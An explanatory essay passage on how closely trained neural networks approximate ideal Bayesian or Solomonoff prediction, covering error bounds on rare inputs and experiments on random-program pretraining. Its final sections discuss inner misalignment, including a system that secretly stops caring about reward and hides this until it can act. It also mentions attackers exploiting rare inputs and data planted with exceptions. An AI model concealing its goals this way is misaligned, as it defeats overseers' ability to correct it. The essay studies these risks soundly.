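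Neth's dilemma was that two sensible approximations may never agree. Li and Teng ask instead how far a single approximation can fall behind the ideal. They add up the squared gaps for both symbols, so their figures for binary data are twice those for the probability of a 1 alone. Write $S(\mu,\rho)$ for the expected total of these squared errors when the data come from task $\mu$, which has prior weight $w$. For the exact mixture, the total is at most $\ln 2$ times $\log_2(1/w)$. For a model within $\eta$ bits of it,

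$$S(\mu,\rho) \;\le\; \frac{e\ln 2}{e-1}\left(\log_2\frac{1}{w} + \frac{\eta}{w}\right),$$

where the constant in front is about 1.1. The total is still finite, so the forecasts eventually become accurate in every task that has some weight. But the new term, $\eta/w$, can be far larger than the old one.

Dominance allows a history to be up to $1/w$ times as likely under $\mu$ as it was in training. If all of the model's errors fall on histories where the ratio reaches $1/w$, an average error of $\eta$ in training becomes $\eta/w$ on data from $\mu$.

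### A rare start

Suppose every training sequence begins with 20 random bits and continues with zeros forever. Each of the $2^{20}$ possible starts is a task with a weight of about one in a million. The ideal predictor assigns 50% probability to each possible value of the first 20 bits and 100% to zero for every bit after that.

We can alter this predictor so that, after one particular start, it forecasts 50% for each of the next 10,485 bits, and leave all its other forecasts alone. Each altered forecast adds one bit of log loss, but only when that start comes up, which happens with probability $2^{-20}$. The average loss rises by $10{,}485 \times 2^{-20}$, just under 0.01 bits.

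| | Ideal predictor | Altered predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Average log loss per sequence, in bits | 20 | 20.01 |
| Average squared error per sequence | 10 | 10.005 |
| Squared error on the sequence with the rare start | 10 | 5,252.5 |

When the outcome is certain, each coin-flip forecast adds 1/2 to the squared error, so the altered forecasts add about 5,242. Li and Teng generalise this construction to any deterministic task and any beginning of its sequence. If the mixture gives that beginning a probability of $q$, a predictor within $\eta$ bits of the ideal can give coin-flip forecasts for the next $\eta/q$ steps, rounded down.

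Coin-flip forecasts are a fairly mild failure. With the same average loss, the predictor could instead make 1,048 forecasts in a row that each gave the true bit a probability of one in 1,024. A single forecast that gave the true bit one chance in a million would add only about 0.00002 bits to the average. If the decisive moment in the malign prior argument is rare enough, a false forecast at that moment barely changes the average loss.

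Better training confines the problem to rarer starts but doesn't remove it. If $\eta$ were a millionth of a bit, the predictor could still make about 1.1 million coin-flip forecasts after a start with a probability of $2^{-40}$.

With the universal prior, $w$ is about $2^{-K}$, so the bound is of order $K + \eta\,2^{K}$. For a 100-bit source, the exact mixture's bound is about 69, while $\eta\,2^K$ is about $10^{28}$ when $\eta = 0.01$. Li and Teng prove that this exponential term is unavoidable. For every positive $\eta$, there are infinitely many sources on which some predictor within $\eta$ bits of the universal mixture has an error of that order.

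The difficulty in the proof is that many sources can share a beginning, which may make the beginning much more likely than any one of them. Li and Teng avoid this by using strings that mark their own end, made of $m$ ones, then a zero, then any $m$ bits. No such string is the beginning of another, so the probabilities the mixture gives them sum to at most one. A standard coding theorem then implies that the mixture gives each string $y$ a probability of at most about $2^{-K(y)}$. If endless zeros follow the string, the whole source takes only a constant number of bits more to describe than the string does, so the beginning is about as improbable under the mixture as the source is. Programs shorter than $m$ bits are too few to produce all $2^m$ strings, so the complexity of these strings has no upper limit as $m$ grows.

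### Why the average hardly changes

The picture is very different if we average over tasks in proportion to their training weights. Li and Teng show that the average error then splits exactly into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu\sim w}\,S(\mu,\rho) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{\mu\sim w}\,S(\mu,\xi) + S(\xi,\rho),$$

and the second part is at most $\eta\ln 2$. At each step, the mixture's forecast is the weighted mean of the tasks' forecasts. Moving away from a mean raises the average squared distance by exactly the square of the move. If two equally likely tasks give probabilities of 20% and 80%, the mixture forecasts 50% and has an average squared error of 0.09 for that symbol. A forecast of 60% raises this to 0.10.

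An $\eta$ of 0.01 therefore adds at most 0.007 to the average error. This rules out widespread failure, because tasks on which the model's forecasts differ from the mixture's by a total squared distance of 1 or more can together hold at most 0.7% of the weight.

The result also depends on how we measure error. Squared Hellinger distance compares the square roots of probabilities, which makes it more sensitive to errors in small ones. Li and Teng give an example with two tasks in which the average excess by this measure is proportional to $\sqrt{\eta}$, so making $\eta$ a hundred times smaller reduces the excess only tenfold.

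### When rare situations become common

People may use a model on a different mix of tasks from the one it trained on. Suppose no task becomes more than $C$ times as likely as it was in training. Li and Teng compare the model with the best mixture for the new frequencies and bound its average excess error by

$$(\ln 2)\left(\sqrt{\log_2 C} + \sqrt{C\eta}\right)^2,$$

which is of order $\log C + C\eta$. The table shows this bound for an exact mixture and for a model with an $\eta$ of 0.01.

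| Largest increase in a task's frequency, $C$ | Exact mixture | Model within 0.01 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 0 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 27.7 |
| 1,048,576 | 13.9 | 7,917 |

In the last row, the sequence with the rare start is certain. The altered predictor's error of 5,252.5 is not far below the theorem's bound, so the bound cannot be tightened much in this case.

Deployment can easily produce a large $C$. An attacker who discovers the rare start can enter it every time. A planner can have the same effect, because it will choose a plan that was rare in training if the model's forecast for it is mistakenly favourable. If a task had no weight in training, there is no finite $C$ and the theorem does not apply.

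Approximation also undermines the guarantees for partly predictable data. For example, if every even bit repeats the bit before it and the odd bits were random in training, an altered predictor could match the ideal one everywhere except along one particular series of odd bits, where it forecasts 50% for every even bit from the eighth pair onwards. The history leading to the eighth even bit has a probability of 1/256, and this probability halves with each later pair, so the total average loss is 1/128, or about 0.008 bits.

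An attacker who supplied those odd bits could stop this predictor from ever predicting the copies. The finite bound for individual tasks does not help, because no task in this training mixture always produces the resulting sequence. The exact reflective predictor is protected against this because its dominance holds on every sequence, however unlikely, but a predictor with a small average shortfall may not have that property.

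### Learning from a finite sample

So far $\eta$ has been a given number. Li and Teng also consider a model that learns from $m$ sequences of fixed length $n$. Its shortfall then includes $\eta_{\text{rep}}$, the smallest shortfall that any model of its type could achieve, and $\eta_{\text{opt}}$, the amount by which its loss on the sample after training exceeds the lowest possible. The chance that the shortfall exceeds the sum of these two terms by any fixed amount falls exponentially as $m$ grows.

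Even so, the expected shortfall can be infinite. In their example, the data are single flips of a fair coin, and the only available models are "always 0" and "1 with probability 1/4". With probability $2^{-m}$, all $m$ flips in the sample are 0 and training selects "always 0". That model gives zero probability to a 1, which comes up half the time, so its expected log loss is infinite, and so is the average over all samples.

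Squared error avoids this because no single forecast can contribute more than 2. The model's expected average excess is at most $\eta_{\text{rep}} + \eta_{\text{opt}}$ plus a term proportional to $n e^{-cm}$, where $c$ depends on the data source. This bound can be weak, because in the proof $c$ contains the square of the probability of the rarest sequence. With a million equally likely starts, the proof gives no useful bound on the chance of coming within 0.01 bits unless there are more than $10^{20}$ training sequences. A better proof might need far fewer.

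A more basic problem is that, as *Learning Universal Predictors* notes, a sufficiently flexible model would minimise its loss on a finite training set by assigning each sequence its frequency in that set, and therefore zero probability to every sequence that never appeared. If we drew $2^{20}$ training sequences from the example with the random starts, about 37% of the possible starts would be missing. A useful model has to generalise to those starts, and its training loss does not directly measure whether it does.

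### Adding the rare cases on purpose

Li and Teng take their results to support adding important but rare tasks to the training data. If a family of tasks makes up a fraction $\lambda$ of the new training mix, the average excess error on that family is of order $\log(1/\lambda) + \eta/\lambda$, no matter how rare the family was before.

Suppose developers devote 1% of training to the sequence with the rare start, and the model still comes within 0.01 bits of the best loss on the new mix. The bound on its error for that sequence falls from 7,917 to about 8.9, while the bound on its average excess for the original mix rises from 0.007 to about 0.03. The same inequality supports replaying some of the old data during fine-tuning. Without replay, $\lambda$ is 1, and the theorem no longer limits the errors on the original tasks.

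This remedy is effective and takes little effort for situations that developers can name and imitate. If they can sort the training tasks into categories, they can also directly minimise the excess loss on the worst category, and the model won't need the labels after training.

A third proposal requires no such knowledge. Training could minimise the average of the squared log loss on whole sequences, which penalises rare but very large losses more heavily. The new term in the error bound is then proportional to $\sqrt{\eta/w}$, which is about 102 in the example where $\eta/w$ is about 10,486. However, $\eta$ now measures the shortfall in squared log loss, so reducing it to 0.01 may be much harder. The optimum is also no longer exactly the Bayesian mixture, and the bound gains a term that grows slowly with the length of the sequence.

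### What a good average score certifies

A test on 100,000 random sequences would probably miss the alteration, because there is a 91% chance that the rare start never comes up, in which case the altered predictor scores exactly as well as the ideal one. Developers of a language model usually cannot calculate $\eta$ from its loss either, because they would need to know the entropy of the data. Genewein and colleagues (2026) list practical bounds on the gap as an open problem and judge that the gap is still large.

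Safety arguments often concern unusual situations. The vault example depends on a forecast about a kind of tampering that people have never understood, and the sealed-room example depends on a forecast about a message with no precedent. Such cases may have very little weight in the training data, in which case a good average score is weak evidence of how well the approximation predicts them, even if the exact mixture would have predicted them well.

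*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model may give only safe answers in a small trial and still reveal dangerous information once it handles billions of requests, simply because it has more chances to fail. The paper extrapolates from the queries most likely to produce a bad answer, and its forecasts work for up to about a thousand times as many queries as were tested.

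Other researchers try to estimate the chance of a failure they have never seen. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studies outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Parulekar and Liu break each rare event into a chain of less rare ones, much as nine successive one-in-ten events make a one-in-a-billion event. They work with small networks, and their estimates depend on a model of the network's internal activity that may be inaccurate in the extreme region they care about.

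The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes a similar obstacle. One of its proposals summarises a network's activity with a simpler model chosen to minimise KL divergence. Because KL divergence is an average, the simpler model may omit a feature that is useless on ordinary inputs but indicates that an action would be lethal. The method therefore shares the weakness in Li and Teng's theorem that it is meant to detect.

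None of this shows that training produces the worst case. Li and Teng suggest that their theorem helps explain why models do well on benchmarks and badly in rare situations, but they report no experiments, and the theorem shows only that such a gap is possible. *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis* provides separate evidence that such gaps occur. A search for mazes that would defeat agents whose average performance matched that of people found surprisingly simple ones. That result concerns agents trained on rewards, and it does not identify the cause of the failures.

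Training also seems unlikely to find the altered predictor, because a network uses the same parameters for many inputs, and "zeros follow every start" is a simpler rule than the same rule with one exception. Ordinary training seems more likely to leave out a rule that only a rare situation needs, since leaving it out adds so little to the training loss. A deliberate exception is more plausible if somebody plants one in the data, or if the network contains something like the agents in the malign prior argument.

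Li and Teng's construction shows that a predictor can have nearly perfect loss and still fail badly in a rare situation. It does not show how common such predictors are or how likely training is to find one, and Bengio and colleagues' safety case depends on both.

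## Whether trained networks behave like ideal predictors

Many different predictors have a low average loss, and theory does not settle which one training will find. Only experiments can show how closely real networks resemble Solomonoff induction. In the most direct experiments, researchers train a network on the output of random programs and then test what else it can predict.

### Training on random programs

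For *Learning Universal Predictors*, Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed a programming language with seven instructions, in which every string of instructions is a valid program. They ran random programs for up to 1,000 steps each and kept up to 256 symbols of output from each. They trained five kinds of network in three sizes on these outputs, using about 64 million sequences per network. The networks included transformers, the design behind current language models, and LSTMs, an older design that reads one symbol at a time and carries a memory forward.

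Nobody can compute the ideal forecasts for such data, so Grau-Moya and colleagues also trained networks on a narrower class of sources, in which the chance of the next bit depends on a limited number of earlier bits. An efficient algorithm computes the exact Bayesian mixture for this class, and the largest transformer's forecasts almost matched it. This is good evidence that training on log loss can in practice produce forecasts close to those of a Bayesian mixture, at least for a narrow class of sources.

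The results on random programs are harder to interpret. Larger networks did better, and losses rose with the length of the program that generated the data, as expected from the theory. Every network's loss was also below a ceiling calculated from that length. But the ceiling is loose, because many other programs may print the same output and Solomonoff induction counts them all. A network's loss could therefore be below the ceiling and still be far above the ideal predictor's.

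The trained networks also clearly departed from the ideal. Transformers trained on random programs were only slightly better than chance at 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. Transformers trained directly on those tasks, or on the narrower class of sources, failed on sequences four times as long as those in training, although Solomonoff's bound on total loss covers sequences of any length.

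### From random computation to real text

*Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (Bloem, 2025) tests whether training of this kind helps with real data. Bloem used LSTMs with random weights instead of random programs. Each one turned noise into partly predictable text, which went into a pool for later LSTMs to transform again. Bloem proves that, under mild conditions, each further round of computation produces a mixture that dominates the previous one, meaning that it gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability the previous mixture gave it. The guaranteed fraction shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, so the proof does not extend to the universal prior.

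Bloem trained transformers on about 20 million of these sequences and no real text, then tested them on Wikipedia, a German book and two collections of computer code. The transformers' loss was well below the 8 bits per character of a predictor that gives every character equal probability. It was also lower than the loss of a simple model that counts short character patterns in the same passage. Larger transformers predicted the real data better than smaller ones.

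Bloem trained a transformer on 20 million synthetic sequences, then trained it further on Wikipedia or on code. It reached about the same final loss as a transformer trained from scratch, but roughly a million sequences sooner. The synthetic training took far more computation than this saved, so the method saves computation overall only if many tasks start from the same pretrained model.

The transformers failed on some very simple patterns, such as six random bits followed by the same bits in reverse. A short program can express that rule, and a good approximation to Solomonoff induction would learn it quickly. The transformers had learned regularities that are common in text, but not short programs in general. Bloem accepts that calling the method "universal" is a slight overstatement.

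### A prior that adapts to the learner

Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, let a second network choose the programs. This generator writes programs in a small universal language, and a learner trains to predict their output. Both start with random weights. The generator earns reward when a program's output would push the learner's weights in the direction they have recently been moving, which suggests that the output has structure the learner can build on. A reward for output that is hard to predict would have favoured programs that print random bytes.

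The learner never trained on natural data, although Cowsik and colleagues used some text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate. They then fitted its loss on natural data to the formula

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-b},$$

where $C$ is the amount of computation and $E$ is the floor that the loss approaches. If $b$ is 0.123, ten times as much computation removes about a quarter of the loss above the floor. The table compares their exponents with published ones for networks trained directly on natural data.

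| Data | Exponent $b$ with self-play | Exponent $b$ with natural data |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 0.123 | 0.048–0.099 |
| Small images | 0.145 | 0.065–0.10 |
| 8-bit audio | 0.260 | 0.12–0.14 |
| Formal mathematics | 0.129 | 0.17 |
| C code | 0.116 | 0.17 |
| DNA | 0.435 | 0.01–0.06 |

The exponents are broadly similar except for DNA, but similar exponents do not imply equally good predictions. A network cannot learn the facts of our world from self-play, so its loss approaches a higher limit.

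The comparison with a fixed prior is more relevant to Solomonoff induction. Cowsik and colleagues trained another learner on randomly drawn programs, with shorter ones more likely. It improved far more slowly than the self-play learner and showed little sign of learning new tasks from examples in its input. The self-play learner came close to 100% accuracy on tasks such as reversing a string. On addition, it first guessed the most common bytes, then copied earlier bytes, became very uncertain after several confident mistakes, and had the right method after about eight examples. A Bayesian mixture would behave similarly as it shifted weight from one hypothesis to another.

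Cowsik and colleagues found no geometric, Fibonacci, quadratic or cubic sequences in 164 million programs from the fixed prior, whereas the generator had produced all four by its 512th round. In this experiment, the way programs were chosen largely determined whether a network learned anything useful with the computation available. *Learning Universal Predictors* nevertheless includes a proof that, under mild conditions, any computable way of choosing programs that rules none out gives a universal prior for some machine, so the choice changes the bound on total loss only by a constant.

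Learners trained on a hand-designed prior of random grammars, which produce nested structures like those of language, beat self-play on text and code but did much worse on images, music and speech. All the networks in these experiments had fewer than 25 million parameters, so it is unclear whether the pattern holds for systems thousands of times larger.

### A test for dominance

In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) tested 26 versions of existing language models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, on streams of digits from a class of 177,591 small programs. Their test uses dominance, which guarantees that if a mixture gives some simple predictor a weight of one tenth, the mixture's total loss never exceeds that predictor's by more than $\log_2 10$, or 3.32 bits. Their simple predictor forecasts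 each symbol from how often it has appeared so far.

None of the models stayed within the 3.32-bit limit. After 24 symbols, the best was 4.5 bits behind the simple predictor, the median 36.5 and the worst 128. Over 256 symbols, the three models closest to the limit settled at 7 to 13 bits behind, while others kept falling further behind.

A steady gap of 7 to 13 bits is compatible with a Bayesian mixture that gives the simple predictor a weight between about 1/128 and 1/8,192. Solomonoff induction does not require a weight of one tenth, so the three models with a steady gap do not clearly fail. The models whose gap kept growing are better evidence that trained networks do not resemble Solomonoff induction, because no fixed weight allows the gap to grow forever. However, 256 symbols cannot show that it would. The models also gave probability to continuations that none of the programs produces,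 which is reasonable for models trained on ordinary text, since such text rarely consists of an unbroken stream of digits.

Zenil and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that training on log loss fits whatever probabilities the data contain, without favouring short programs, and that more computation improves the fit without changing this. They consider recent systems such as Fable and Astra better candidates because they believe these systems combine language models with explicit symbolic methods, but they still consider them limited.

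The theoretical argument matches the derivation in the previous section, where the weights in the ideal mixture were the frequencies of the training tasks. A perfectly trained language model would be an ideal predictor of text like its training data. If it also prefers short programs in unfamiliar situations, that preference has to come from the data, the network's design or the way training adjusts its parameters.

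### Induction from an information vantage point

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, argue that some such preference is unavoidable. Suppose an unknown function takes whole numbers from 0 to 18 to whole numbers in the same range, and we have seen that it takes 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. We want to predict its value at 0. The function that leaves every number unchanged fits these observations and gives 0, which is the obvious guess. The function $x^3-4x^2-6x+9$, taken modulo 19, also fits them and gives 9. In all, $19^{16}$ functions fit, and equal numbers of them give each of the 19 possible values at 0. Past experience with similar functions does not help, because deciding which lessons to carry over is a learning problem of the same kind.

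Their solution is to prefer hypotheses that are accessible, meaning that a short program can produce them from information the learner already has. They call that information the learner's vantage point, written as a string $q$. For an AI system with a command line, $q$ would include its own files and everything it can download. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but a command that fetches it is short, so *Hamlet* is simple from this vantage point. Let $M^q$ be Solomonoff induction in which every program can read $q$ without $q$ counting toward the program's length.

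Now take a rival predictor $\mu_p$ with code $p$. To measure what the rival already knew about the data $x$, Ebtekar and colleagues define

$$MI^q(p:x) = \log_2\frac{M^{p,q}(x)}{M^q(x)},$$

where $M^{p,q}$ can read both $p$ and $q$. This is the number of bits that access to $p$ would save $M^q$ on $x$. Their main theorem is

$$\text{loss of } M^q \text{ on } x \;-\; \text{loss of } \mu_p \text{ on } x \;\le\; MI^q(p:x) + c,$$

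where $c$ depends only on the universal machine. The proof is short. A predictor that can read $p$ can also run it, so $M^{p,q}$ does about as well as the rival. The rival's lead over $M^q$ is therefore at most about what $M^q$ would gain from reading $p$.

Under the older bound, the rival can lead by as many bits as its program contains. If that program included a billion random bits with no bearing on the data, the older bound would be useless, but the new bound would stay small. A rival that had stored the answers to 1,000 unpredictable yes-or-no questions could lead by 1,000 bits, but no short program can reliably produce such a rival from $q$. A second theorem shows that the expected value of $MI^q(p:x)$ is at most about the length of the program that generates $p$.

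This answers the objection about arbitrary machines better than the usual appeal to unlimited data does. If the learner can reach a more suitable programming language, $q$ already contains it, and using it takes only a short pointer. The theorem still bounds only total loss, so it permits a serious error at a critical moment. It also doesn't settle the malign prior argument, because a hypothesis that contains manipulative agents could use $q$ to pick out our world in very few bits, just as a direct hypothesis could.

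### What counts as simple for a network

The theorem describes $M^q$, which no computer can run, and Ebtekar and colleagues call the evidence that modern systems resemble it preliminary. They cite a result by Gon Buzaglo and colleagues that an untrained wide network with randomly chosen weights is disproportionately likely to compute a function that a much narrower network could also compute. A random search for weights that fit the data will therefore tend to find such functions. Another result, by Arthur Jacot, relates a measure of the size of a network's weights to the size of the smallest circuit that computes the same function, but nobody knows whether ordinary training minimises that measure.

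Ebtekar and colleagues also point out that training data alone cannot explain the results of the experiments with random programs. A network could fit the training sequences perfectly and still predict anything on new ones. Since the networks did generalise to some extent, their design or training must already have favoured suitable functions.

But a short program can require a large circuit. A circuit without loops needs a separate copy of a rule for each application, so a bias towards small circuits, as in Christiano's question about the smallest circuit, penalises computation. The malign prior argument relies on short programs that run for an enormous time, so it would be much weaker for a network biased towards small circuits.

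A transformer also computes each forecast in a fixed number of layers. *Learning Universal Predictors* notes that simulating a program step by step would take one layer per step, although networks can find shortcuts for some programs. A model that writes out its reasoning before answering can carry out many more steps. Ebtekar and colleagues treat this as a move towards universal computation, so reasoning models may resemble Solomonoff induction more closely than the small networks in these experiments do.

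One could test this by comparing a network's total loss on data from programs of equal length but very different running times. If the loss depended mainly on program length, that would support the comparison with Solomonoff induction. If it rose steeply with running time, a preference for small circuits would be the better explanation. Repeating the dominance test on the largest models with longer streams could also show whether their losses relative to simple predictors level off.

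Some accounts of generalisation need no universal prior. Standard learning theory shows that a learner restricted to a small enough class of hypotheses will do about as well on new data as on its training data. Ebtekar and colleagues reply that this does not explain why the class contains a good hypothesis. But a prior suited to the data people collect could explain that without being universal. Sterkenburg describes the orthodox view that every learning method relies on assumptions that suit some circumstances and not others. The success of random grammars on text fits this view well. Ebtekar and colleagues make a strong case that learning needs some prior preference, but a weaker case that the preference in real networks is universal.

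### When a predictor also acts

The evidence so far concerns networks trained only to predict, but developers usually train language models further with rewards. In the earlier example, a coin was equally likely to land heads 90% or 10% of the time, so after one head the right forecast for another is 82%. If developers then reward the network for naming the next result correctly, its best policy is to say "heads" every time. The probability it gives to the word "heads" should therefore rise to 100%, because that number is now a choice of action and no longer a forecast.

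In *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, Suwandi (2026) treats the model that predicts the world's responses separately from the policy that chooses actions, even when one network does both. A low loss on the actions does not guarantee accurate predictions of their consequences. Suwandi also notes that earlier work comparing networks with Solomonoff induction does not establish that any deployed predictor is close to the ideal mixture.

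Planning makes the remaining errors more important because, as the previous section noted, a planner tends to choose rarely tried actions whose value its model overestimates. Suppose the model's average shortfall was 0.01 bits in training, where such an action came up once in 1,000 runs, and the planner now takes it every time but otherwise behaves as in training. Suwandi's bound on the shortfall then rises to 10 bits. If the environment was also rare in training, the two effects can multiply.

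Suwandi gives a more useful bound for planners that mostly stay on familiar ground. With total reward scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the model's error about the value of a policy is at most

$$\delta + \sqrt{\frac{(\ln 2)\,c\,\eta}{2}}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the average shortfall in training, and $\delta$ is the chance that the policy reaches a situation more than $c$ times as likely as it was in training. With $\eta = 0.01$, $c = 10$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the error could still be almost 0.2. A very good predictor may therefore be too inaccurate to choose between two plans of similar value.

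### Does reward training produce a reward-seeker?

Better predictions would not settle which goal the policy pursues. In inner misalignment, training produces a system with a different goal from the one the rewards were meant to teach. One objection on this point is that AIXI has a built-in goal. Wyeth replied that false beliefs about what produces reward could make AIXI behave as if it had the wrong goal. Michael Cohen said in the discussion of *The AIXI perspective on AI safety* that researchers first described inner misalignment within the AIXI framework, though he doubts that it is likely in very advanced agents.

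Wyeth's reply shows that AIXI can reproduce some of the same behaviour, but the cause is different. An agent with a false belief about rewards would change its behaviour if convincing evidence corrected the belief, whereas a system that cared about something else could carry on as before even if it knew exactly where the rewards came from.

AIXI cannot represent this second kind of system unless we give it a different goal from the start. Alex Turner summarises the underlying point as "reward is not the optimization target", meaning that rewards shape what a network does, but the network need not pursue them. Wyeth answers that the difference may shrink as companies continue training systems while they work on long tasks. Such a system might receive many rewards during a single task, and developers might also show it the rewards directly, which would bring it closer to AIXI's situation.

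Wyeth describes three ways in which a system might nevertheless stop pursuing reward.

- Rewards no longer change the system's weights once it is in use, so whatever it was optimising in training stops making sense.
- The system becomes much more capable, thinks about its own situation and stops caring about reward, but hides this until it has a chance to act.
- The system only ever cared about a proxy that happened to match reward, and the two come apart when something changes, such as the year.

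After talking to Cohen, Wyeth takes the hidden change of mind less seriously than before, and the proxy even less seriously. Training covers a huge range of tasks and several large changes in conditions, and it reinforces little besides getting reward. Wyeth also asks why a new year could derail the system's goal but not its abilities.

There is reason to expect prediction and goal pursuit to differ. A system that predicts badly after the new year can correct itself when its predictions fail, whereas pursuing a proxy produces no errors by the system's own standards. If rewards no longer change the weights, nothing corrects the proxy. Wyeth's argument is stronger for systems that keep learning from rewards while in use, though the correction might still come too late.

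Another commenter suggested using AIXI as a baseline and asking when trained agents resemble it. An experiment could train agents in settings where reward and a proxy always coincide, then separate the two and tell the agents clearly where the rewards now come from. Agents that switched to the new source would support Wyeth, as would agents that lost their skill and their aim together. Agents that skilfully pursued the proxy would support the critics, especially if this became more common in more capable systems. Switching would be weaker evidence than skilled pursuit of the proxy, because a system that had stopped caring about reward and was hiding it would also switch.
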